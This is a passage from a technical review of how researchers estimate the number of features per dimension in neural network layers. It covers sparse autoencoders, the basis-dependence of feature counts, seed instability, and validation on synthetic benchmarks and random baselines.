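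Dictionary size is not an upper bound on the number of features either, because SAEs miss some. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes its set of features as incomplete and reports that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from their SAE of 4,096 latents, they kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. An SAE with 32 times as many latents kept 94.5%. The rest could be lost because some features have no latent or because the values for features that have one are inaccurate.

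Researchers can use a dictionary to get a lower bound on the number of features if they verify its latents individually. They would need to show that each latent responds to a different property of the input and affects the output accordingly, and that none is a combination of others. Finding more than m such latents would show that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues came closest to verifying latents this way with four, for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, in a layer with 512 neurons.

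## How the choice of feature basis changes the answer

Nearly every measure so far starts from a list of features, which comes from the design of a toy model or from an SAE. The participation ratio and effective rank are exceptions because they need only the activation vectors. But several lists can describe the same activations, so the same measure can have several values for one layer, even when each is calculated correctly.

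### Eight features or sixteen

Suppose each input to a layer of width eight shows one object with one of four colours and one of four shapes, and all sixteen combinations are equally common. The layer has one axis for each colour and one for each shape. A red circle has a coordinate of 1 on the red and circle axes and 0 on the other six.

One list of features for this layer contains the four colours and the four shapes. Another contains the sixteen combinations of colour and shape, and its direction for a red circle, for example, is the sum of the red and circle axes. Exactly one combination is active on each input, with value 1, so both lists give the same activation vector.

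| Measure | Colours and shapes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 1 | 2 |
| Largest cosine between two directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dimensionality D_i of each feature | 1 | 0.4 |
| ψ, with one latent per feature | 1 | 2 |
| Packing degree with a ReLU readout | 0 | 2 |
| Participation ratio of the activations | 6 | 6 |

Each combination shares its colour with three others and its shape with another three, so it has a cosine of 0.5 with six others, and D_i is 1/(1 + 6/4) = 0.4, the same as for the pentagon. All sixteen combinations are still readable. For example, adding the red and circle coordinates, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU gives 1 for red circles and 0 for everything else. The participation ratio is 6 rather than 8 because every object has exactly one colour and one shape, which removes one dimension of variation from each group of four.

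The gap between the two feature counts grows with the number of attributes and values. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes make 200 features if each colour and each shape counts as one, or 10,000 if each combination does. A layer of width 200 would therefore have either 1 or 50 features per dimension.

### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to distinguish superposition from composition, two ideas that people often confuse. In composition, independent features such as "green" and "square" combine to represent an object. A layer with eight axes, one for each of four colours and four shapes, uses composition alone. At the other extreme, a dense code represents all sixteen coloured shapes with four on/off neurons, as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. A linear probe cannot read most colours or shapes from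 the dense code, and Olah treats the sixteen combinations as its features, which gives four features per neuron.

Olah argues that the two strategies compete. A layer of m on/off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n cannot exceed m. Items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so the layer can store up to 2^m of them, although reading them back requires a nonlinearity. Eight neurons can therefore hold eight freely combining features or 256 mutually exclusive items. A count of features per dimension means little unless we know how freely the features can combine. Real features probably lie between these extremes. The colours and shapes, for example, use only 16 of the 256 patterns, and the unused patterns leave room for storing other features in superposition.

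The two lists also imply different things about inputs with more than one object. In the layer with eight axes, a red circle and a blue square together produce the same vector as a red square and a blue circle. A layer with a separate neuron for each combination would distinguish them. A neuron in the next layer could use a linear function of those sixteen neurons to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. No linear function of the eight axes can do this, because its values for the first two objects add up to the same total as its values for the other two.

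A successful linear probe does not show which list of features to use. A probe for "red" works perfectly on the layer with sixteen neurons by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red combinations, but Olah does not think such a layer should be understood as having a "red" feature.

A network could also keep track of which colour belongs to which shape by adding vectors that label the objects. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses such labels, which encode information by reference and have no meaning in terms of the input. A researcher who counts only directions with a recognisable meaning would leave them out.

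### Why an SAE may learn the combinations

An SAE can reconstruct the colour-shape layer perfectly with either list. The L1 penalty is lower for the combinations, as in the earlier example with features A and B, because the total activation is √2 instead of 2. But the SAE needs at least sixteen latents to learn all the combinations, so the researcher's choice of K can determine which list it learns.

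The training objective can favour a large dictionary even when the data contain no combinations of features. Shi and colleagues review a test by Makelov and colleagues in which every data point comes from one of two round clouds in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 random directions had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents. Counting latents in the larger dictionary would give 10 features per dimension, instead of the 0.02 given by the two-latent dictionary.

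In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs for a Gemma model. They call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature on the list breaks down into others.

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE now adds it twice. The cosine similarity between decoder columns predicted the outcome fairly well. For GPT-2, latents whose highest similarity with any column of the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and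 these are called novel latents. The others, called reconstruction latents, can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Larger SAEs therefore find new information, which supports using wider dictionaries to count features. But some of the larger SAE's reconstruction latents each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a latent for blue squares would resemble latents for "blue" and "square".

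Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE instead of on activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and was trained on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four meta-latents active per column. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model was given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

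GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions in this layer, so the dictionary has 64 directions per dimension and the meta-SAE has three. The smaller number is not a better estimate of the number of features, because the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the decoder columns, and Leask and colleagues also chose its size. The 55% is well above chance, since by a rough calculation the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of the variance of a random column. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the meta-SAE reconstructs weights, and the test involved no activations or interventions, so the model may not represent "Einstein" by combining these parts.

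Leask and colleagues treat a large SAE's latents as combinations, whereas Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, treat them as the parts that make up a smaller SAE's latents. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models and used the largest SAE's directions as stand-ins for atomic features. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, for example, a latent for the prefix "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction.

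We cannot determine which of these views is right from linear decomposition alone. In the colour-shape layer, "red circle" is the sum of "red" and "circle". But the average of the four red combinations is "red" plus a vector that is the same for every colour, so we can also build the colours from the combinations.

Peng and colleagues suspect that many combinations come from allowing too few active latents. In one series, the best latent for the prefix "a" got worse as the SAE grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. Likewise, in the colour-shape layer, allowing only one active latent per input rules out the list of eight.

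### Different seeds, different lists

Even with the width and sparsity fixed, the features an SAE finds depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if it has the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

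By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The share fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared over 90% of their latents. Barez and colleagues add that frequent and semantically clear features tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

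Changing the seed does not change K, so the count can look stable even when the latents differ. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in no other SAE. Pooled together, these latents alone number about 9 × 0.35 = 3.15 times as many as one SAE has, before counting any that several SAEs share. Some of these latents had clear meanings, so we cannot dismiss all of them as noise.

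Directions that differ between SAEs trained with different seeds may not be additional features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that these SAEs can find the same subspace but different directions within it. In a synthetic test with 100 features, 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but not the 20. When 20 directions are crowded into a plane, other directions in that plane can reconstruct the activations nearly as well. A count pooled across seeds would then include many alternative descriptions of the same two dimensions.

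SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can still produce different lists. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B only 2% of latents matched closely. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper proves that latents will match one-to-one with enough data if, among other conditions, every solution with the lowest possible loss contains the same features. The colour-shape layer fails this condition when two latents can be active and there is no L1 penalty, because both lists then have zero loss.

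Peng and colleagues report more favourable results. About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the principal components of the same collections shared at most 15%. Like Paulo and Belrose, they used a cosine threshold of 0.7, but they compared only decoder directions, so their rule is looser.

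Persistence across sizes is good evidence that an SAE's directions are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence for superposition. One of the models has about 2,970 persistent directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which is less than one per dimension. A set of persistent directions that outnumbered the dimensions would have to come from the larger SAEs.

### Changing the coordinates

Even for a fixed list of features, several measures depend on the coordinates we use for the activation vectors. A rotation preserves every overlap and every D_i, but a general invertible matrix M does not. If we replace h with Mh and the next layer's weights U with UM⁻¹, the next layer still receives UM⁻¹Mh = Uh, so the network computes the same function, but the feature directions change from W to MW.

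For example, if two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and M has the columns (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), then M leaves the first feature in place and moves the second to (0.5, 0.866), 60° from the first. The next layer can still read the first feature without interference by using the vector (1, −0.577), whose inner product with the second direction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The vector (0, 1.155) does the same for the second feature.

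| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 1 | 1 |
| R² of the best linear readout | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between the directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| D_i of each feature | 1 | 0.8 |
| Participation ratio of the activations | 2 | 1.6 |
| Packing degree with a linear readout | 0 | 1 |

(The R² and participation ratio assume independent features of equal variance.) The packing degree changes because features must overlap to count towards it.

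The leverage score ℓ_i is an upper limit on D_i and stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates M. If the columns of W span the layer, choosing M = (WW^T)^(−1/2) makes every D_i equal to its leverage score, and the D_i then add up to m. A total below m can therefore result from the choice of coordinates.

A real network limits the choice of M. If a ReLU acts directly on the layer, we can reorder the neurons or rescale them by positive factors, but mixing them would change the result. Dividing each activation vector by its length allows rotations but not stretching. SAE training also depends on the coordinates, because squared error does. If we stretch one axis by a factor of ten, errors along it count a hundred times as much, and the SAE may learn a different dictionary. This can change an SAE-based count even though n/m stays the same for a fixed list of features.

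Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing the inner product on causal grounds. If we apply an invertible matrix M to a language model's hidden state h, and the inverse transpose of M to the token vectors in its output head, every token's score stays the same, so the ordinary angles between token vectors have no fixed meaning. The researchers call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, such as a word's language and the gender it expresses. They require an inner product that makes the directions of such concepts orthogonal. Under their assumptions, x^T C⁻¹ y is one such inner product, where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors.

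This inner product gives angles a meaning, but it makes some overlap statistics useless. Under it, the mean-centered token vectors form a tight frame in every model, so their total squared overlap is as small as their lengths allow, whatever the model has learned. The inner product also cannot remove superposition, because at most m directions can be mutually orthogonal under any inner product.

The directions can be ambiguous even when the coordinates, the number of features and the inputs that activate them are fixed. In the earlier example, a layer stores "animal" along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for birds. We can also write a bird's activation vector as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1). One feature is still active on all animals and the other only on birds, but their directions are now 135° apart instead of 90°, and D_i for unit columns is 0.67 instead of 1. Peng and colleagues give the general form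 of this identity, which applies whenever one feature implies another.

### Features with more than one dimension

Counting directions as features assumes that each feature needs only one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) challenges this assumption with the days of the week and months of the year, which some language models represent in circles. The circle of days spans two dimensions, and we could count its features in at least three ways. Counting the day of the week as one feature gives 0.5 features per dimension, counting the two coordinates gives 1, and counting a direction for each day gives 3.5.

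The same doubt applies to the pentagon, since its five directions could also be the five values of one feature, such as which weekday it is.

The paper calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if it does not split into independent parts or into lower-dimensional parts that never occur together. Under this rule, five rays from the origin split into five one-dimensional features, while a continuous ring of points does not split. Tight clusters around a circle fall in between, so a researcher has to judge how much blur between clusters makes them a ring.

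SAEs can cover a curved feature with many latents, so they do not settle how much superposition a network uses. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, in which five SAE architectures levelled off only at far more latents than the number of dimensions each curved feature occupied.

Counting features can also miss superposition. Suppose a layer with m = 100 dimensions represents 60 circular features, each in its own plane. The layer has only 0.6 features per dimension, but 60 independent planes would need 120 dimensions, so the features must share some. We can detect this by adding up the dimensions each feature needs and dividing by m, which gives 1.2. By this measure, the circle of days scores 2/2 = 1 whichever pair of axes we choose in its plane, and five sparse features in a pentagon still score 5/2. The method works only if we know which directions belong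 to the same feature.

### Ways to choose a list

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. Someone who wants to control a model's use of colour would naturally choose a dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes, but a single latent for red circles is more convenient for detecting them. This is sensible advice for using SAEs, but it makes the number of features per dimension depend on the researcher's purpose as well as on the layer.

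Choosing features by their causal effect makes the list reflect more closely what the network uses. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent that direction, while an SAE trained end to end to preserve the network's output used two. A count weighted by reconstruction would include hundreds of latents that the network hardly uses.

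Selecting features by their causal effects also involves choices. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), as reviewed by Shi and colleagues, built one direction for each token in the vocabulary from the average effect of the layer's activations on that token's probability. Sparse combinations of these directions captured only 6% to 7% of the variance of typical concept vectors. Yet swapping this component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. The method finds what matters for the output, but it can't be used to count features because its number of directions always equals the vocabulary size.

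Steering doesn't separate the two lists in the colour-shape layer either, because pushing the activations along "red circle" is the same operation as pushing them along "red" and "circle" together. A better test would change red to blue for each of the four shapes and compare the effects. If the effect is the same every time, the eight features predict all sixteen combinations. If the effects differ, the layer may still store only colours and shapes, since later layers can compute combinations from them.

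Choosing the basis with the shortest description gives a definite answer, but that basis may not be the one with fewer features. With eight latents for the colours and shapes, naming the two active ones takes 2 × 3 = 6 bits. With sixteen latents for the combinations, naming the one active latent takes 4 bits. The combinations therefore have the shorter description, unless we also count the bits needed to send the decoder, which has 128 entries for the combinations and 64 for the colours and shapes.

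Peng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions only one dictionary is efficient. Suppose a dictionary of K latents describes every activation vector exactly with at most k active latents, and its directions stay well separated in sparse combinations. Suppose also that the inputs activate every set of k latents, with enough variation in their strengths. Then no other such dictionary can use fewer than k active latents on every input, and any with fewer than K latents must use at least 2k active latents on some input.

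In the colour-shape layer, the combinations meet these conditions with k = 1, because each occurs alone. The eight colours and shapes form the smaller dictionary, which needs two active latents, the theorem's 2k. The eight do not meet the conditions with k = 2, because no input has two colours and the strengths never vary. On this data, the theorem therefore supports counting sixteen features. If every pair of the eight also occurred on its own, including pairs of colours, and their strengths varied independently, it would support counting eight. The layer's axes would be the same in both cases, so the feature count depends on the inputs. For a language model, nobody can check whether the inputs are varied enough, so Peng and colleagues test the theory through its predictions about persistent directions.

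A report can also give a range of values across several feature lists. The range would be 1 to 2 features per dimension for the colour-shape layer, and 1 to 128 latents per dimension for Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, which is too wide to be informative. Including only lists that meet a stated reconstruction standard would narrow the range. Squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14 between the smallest and largest of these SAEs, so a strict limit would exclude the smaller ones. It would not exclude large dictionaries with many latents for combinations of features, so the upper end needs a separate rule, such as counting only latents that recur across seeds. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss.

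## Tests on networks whose true features are known

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they can't check a count of them. With synthetic data, they choose the features and their directions, then run an estimator on the activations and compare the result with the features they chose.

The comparison should cover the number of features, their directions, and the ordering of networks by degree of superposition, because an estimator can get one right and the others wrong. For example, an SAE trained on the pentagon could learn five directions that are all rotated by 36° from the planted ones. The count, the overlaps and every D_i would be correct, but no latent would point along a planted feature. An estimator that always returns half the true count ranks networks correctly, but it reports 0.75 features per dimension for a layer that has 1.5, so it misses the superposition.

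### Validation on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested their entropy-based count F on 100 toy models. Each model compressed 20 features into five neurons, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. Sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999. For each model they collected 10,000 activation vectors and trained an SAE with 40 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

Each toy model has 20 planted features but may represent fewer, because toy models drop features when inputs are dense. Bereska and colleagues therefore used the weights W to get a reference value for how many features each model represents. F and the Frobenius count each had a correlation of 0.99 with this reference when computed from the weights, and F had a correlation of 0.94 when computed from SAE activations.

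The paper does not give a formula for the reference, so it may also be an entropy measure. In that case, the 0.94 shows only that computing F from the SAE and from the weights gives similar results. A different weight-based reference might not change much. If k columns have norm 1 and the rest are zero, the Frobenius count and the exponential of the entropy of the columns' shares both equal k. Neither count depends on the angles between columns, so the test would not have revealed an error about directions.

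A high correlation is also weak evidence that an estimate's absolute values are accurate. An estimate equal to half the reference plus 1 has a correlation of 1 with the reference, but gives 1.5 features per dimension when the reference is 1 and 3 when the reference is 4. Because the models differed by design only in sparsity, any quantity that rises steadily with sparsity would also correlate with the number of represented features. A stronger test would compare models with the same sparsity that represent different numbers of features.

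The correlation stayed stable across most of the settings that Bereska and colleagues tried, with L1 coefficients from 0.001 to 10 and dictionaries from 2 to 32 times the layer's width. It fell when the L1 coefficient was 10, and when the dictionary was either too small for the features or large enough to split them. This stability supports their advice to use F for ranking networks measured with the same settings.

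The Frobenius count failed on the SAE weights, giving 0.1 to 0.7 features per dimension when the expected range was 1 to 4. Bereska and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty changing the weights, but a penalty of 0.1 seems too weak for that. Their encoder and decoder share weights, so when a feature is active alone, a latent whose column has norm c reconstructs it at about c² times its true value. If that value is uniform between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at c ≈ 0.98. Ignoring interference, an SAE with one such latent for each of 20 features would have a Frobenius count of about 3.8 per dimension. The low values suggest that the SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly, or that the calculation used a different divisor.

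### Compressed programs

Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, in the hope of a more controlled test. They compiled one program that reverses a sequence and another that sorts it. They then compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions with a learned matrix W and reconstructed them as ReLU(W^T W x). For comparison, they trained transformers of the same shape from scratch.

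F settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, in both the compiled and the trained models. The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions, so ψ started at about 0.3. It rose towards 1 as the number of dimensions shrank to 12. Below 12 dimensions, F fell too, so ψ did not rise above 1, and the models eventually stopped working.

This is useful evidence that the measure does not indicate superposition in every network. The SAEs had 100 latents, so at a width of 12, ψ could have been as high as 8.3. The result is a weaker check on the number of features, because the figures of 12 and 10 come from F and not from an independent count of the programs' variables.

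Bereska and colleagues suggest that the models avoid superposition because sequence tasks lack sparse inputs, but this may not be the whole explanation. The programs use five different tokens, so a feature for one particular token is zero at about 80% of positions. At that sparsity, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues already stores four features in two dimensions.

### From two features per dimension to thirty-two

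Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, made an early attempt to infer the number of planted features from the size of the dictionary. Their method works only if an SAE with enough latents finds every planted direction, so that any further latents are superfluous.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested that condition in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They note that earlier synthetic tests typically had only about two features per dimension. Their test has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with directions drawn at random and about 20 features active on each input. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active, to match the synthetic data.

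The table shows the share of planted features recovered by four kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Recovery is judged by the cosine similarity between a planted feature and its nearest latent. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input over a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any activation below it. Matryoshka SAEs order their latents and train nested subsets, such as the first thousand, to reconstruct the activations on their own.

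| SAE | All features equally frequent | Frequencies spread over four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

For BatchTopK, the 0.1% means that three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeds because its hard limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

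Three of the four SAEs in the table found almost none of the equally frequent features. But if all 3,200 latents fire, a dictionary count still gives the planted number, 32 features per dimension, for every SAE. If the latents fire about equally, ψ is also about 32. The count is right only because the researchers set the dictionary width to the true number of features, which they could not do for a language model.

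### Explained variance without recovery

The SAEs that failed still explained 67% to 73% of the activations' variance. When features are equally frequent, random directions can explain about as much. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to a given activation vector have an average cosine of about 0.28 with it. Each is a poor match, but their errors point in different directions and partly cancel when we add them. By a rough calculation, the plain sum of the 20, suitably scaled, explains about 62% of the vector's squared length, and the best weighted sum explains about 68%.

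When the planted features have unequal frequencies, the most frequent 8% contribute about 55% of the variance, so an SAE can learn those and approximate the rest. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs mostly recover the most frequent features. In this setting, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. Explained variance therefore did not show which SAE had found more features.

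The test is also harder than it looks, because a one-step readout cannot identify the active features even with the exact planted directions. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference at each readout has a standard deviation of roughly √(20/100) = 0.45, compared with a signal of about 1. Some of the 3,180 inactive features will have large readouts by chance, so only about seven of the 20 largest readouts would belong to active features.

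The right answer here depends on what the estimator is meant to count. The data contain 32 planted features per dimension, but a linear map followed by a ReLU would recover few, if any, of them to within a tolerance of 0.1. The packing degree that Shi and colleagues define would therefore be close to 0 for that class of decoder. An estimator of recoverable features should return far less than 32, while an estimator of planted directions should return 32. Returning 32 is possible in principle, since TopK found nearly all the planted directions when they were equally frequent.

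### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with features that are easier to read. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or 21 per dimension, with about 34 active on each input. The same estimate of interference gives a standard deviation of √(34/768) = 0.21 relative to a typical active feature. Logistic regression probes, which have access to the true labels, detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of active cases detected.)

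Of the features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and a few are far more frequent than most.

The standard SAE for this benchmark has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a narrow SAE because they believe language models have more features than any SAE has latents. Their main measure of direction recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the highest average absolute cosine that can be reached by pairing each latent with a different planted feature.

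No SAE came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and the best F1 score, about 0.88. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a later audit with 35 SAEs of five kinds, reports MCC values between 0.56 and 0.79. The probes did much better on the same activations, so most of the shortfall comes from the SAEs rather than from missing information in the layer.

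The benchmark tests directions but not the number of features. The MCC averages over the 4,096 pairs and leaves out the 12,288 planted features without a partner. An SAE could therefore reach an MCC of 1 with only 4,096 latents, and a dictionary count would give 5.3 features per dimension instead of 21. The MCC also doesn't show how many latents are right. An MCC of 0.75 could mean that every latent has a cosine of 0.75 with its partner, or that 71% match perfectly and the rest have cosines of about 0.15, no better than random directions.

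### Ordering networks by superposition

In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features and an average of 25 active latents. The planted degree of superposition therefore ranged from 64 features per dimension down to about 11.

The proxy that Gorton and Lewis used for ResNet18 depends on SAE reconstruction error rising with superposition. In these tests, it did for four of the five kinds of SAE. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, instead explained more variance as superposition increased, although their MCC and F1 scores fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit improves reconstruction by using chance overlaps between directions. The proxy would therefore rank these synthetic layers correctly with most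 SAEs but in reverse order with matching pursuit.

Their own index of superposition instead averages each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature, and is about 0.15 for the standard benchmark. They estimate that a billion features would give a similar value in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. That would be about 434,000 features per dimension, some 20,000 times as many as in the benchmark. Success on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an estimator could count that many features.

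### How the settings change the score

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, with 20 and with 100 active latents per input. The table gives the mean cosine between planted features and their best-matching latents, with the explained variance in brackets.

| SAE | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 (0.90) | 0.83 (0.95) |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 (0.84) | 0.50 (0.89) |
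| BatchTopK | 0.32 (0.80) | 0.49 (0.89) |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 (0.77) | 0.38 (0.84) |

Every SAE recovered directions better with 100 active latents, though the data have only 34 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision, because latents also fire when their features are absent. Chanin reports that MCC stays high at large L0, while F1 declines past an optimum for most kinds of SAE. The L0 that gives the best directions can therefore give worse activations, and F depends on the activations.

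Matryoshka SAEs come last in this table, although they led in the original benchmark. The two studies trained their SAEs differently. The dictionary widths probably differed too, because Korznikov and colleagues could not have reached an average cosine of 0.83 with 16,384 nearly orthogonal features if they had kept their 3,200 latents. TopK, the best in their table, was not among the five kinds that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. A ranking of architectures from one study may therefore not hold in the other, even on the same synthetic data.

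Dictionary width affects what the latents represent. When an SAE has fewer latents than the data have features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. A very wide SAE can match planted features more closely by chance, since adding latents can only bring the nearest one closer to each feature. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given feature, and with 320,000 directions this rises to about 0.44. Papers that report a score based on nearest latents should therefore also report the score of a random dictionary of the same size.

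The matching rule matters most for latents that mix features. A latent halfway between two orthogonal features has a cosine of 0.71 with each. It recovers both at a threshold of 0.7 and neither at 0.8, while one-to-one matching pairs it with only one of them, at a score of 0.71. In the more extreme case of the rotated pentagon, each planted direction is 36° from the nearest latent, a cosine of 0.81, so all five pass a threshold of 0.8. Each latent also points exactly opposite to a planted direction, so matching on absolute cosines, as the MCC does, gives a perfect score of 1. But a latent's activation cannot be negative, so the latent would not fire when only the opposite feature is active.

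### What a perfect SAE would return

An estimate can be wrong because of the SAE or because of the measure. To distinguish the two causes, Chanin adds an oracle to the comparison, a dictionary with the exact planted directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. This comparison revealed a flaw in Spurious Correlation Removal, a benchmark that deletes latents to remove a bias from a probe. At its standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle.

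A measure can also fail by giving nearly every SAE the same score. Probes that used the 16 most useful latents to detect a single planted feature were over 99% accurate on almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' MCC values differed widely.

We can apply the oracle test to F using the data of Korznikov and colleagues. Active features have the same average strength, so each feature's share of total activation is proportional to its frequency. If all features are equally frequent, a perfect SAE has F = 3,200 and ψ = 32, the planted value. With the unequal frequencies, which are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^(−5.5) to 10^(−1.2), a perfect SAE has an F of about 880 and a ψ of about 8.8, both too low by a factor of 3.6.

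The toy-model validation could not reveal this problem because all 20 features in each model were equally frequent. A fuller validation would report the planted number, the oracle's value and the trained SAE's value. Any difference between the first two comes from the measure, while training accounts for any difference between the oracle's value and the trained SAE's.

### Frozen random directions

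Besides planted-feature tests, which check whether an estimator finds features that are present, researchers need negative controls, in which there are no features to find or the SAE cannot have found them. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions whose decoder or encoder stayed fixed at random values. In a third version, the soft-frozen decoder, each column could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, using the better of two random initialisations for each frozen version.

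| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing column shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most related to a concept. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. In automated tests of how well a description predicts when a latent fires, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

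Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than you might expect from its name. A latent that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that direction. The closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with that feature.

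The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control for measures that use decoder directions. Only 0.5% of its latents were dead, compared with 0.1% for the trained SAE, so counting live latents gives almost the same result for the random directions (31.8 features per dimension) as for the learned ones (32.0). The overlaps between random directions depend only on how they were drawn, so they also contain no information about the model's features. A frozen SAE should fail any test of whether its directions are features. If a measure gives nearly the same number for frozen and trained SAEs, that number is not evidence about the features the trained SAE has learned.

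### Randomly initialised transformers

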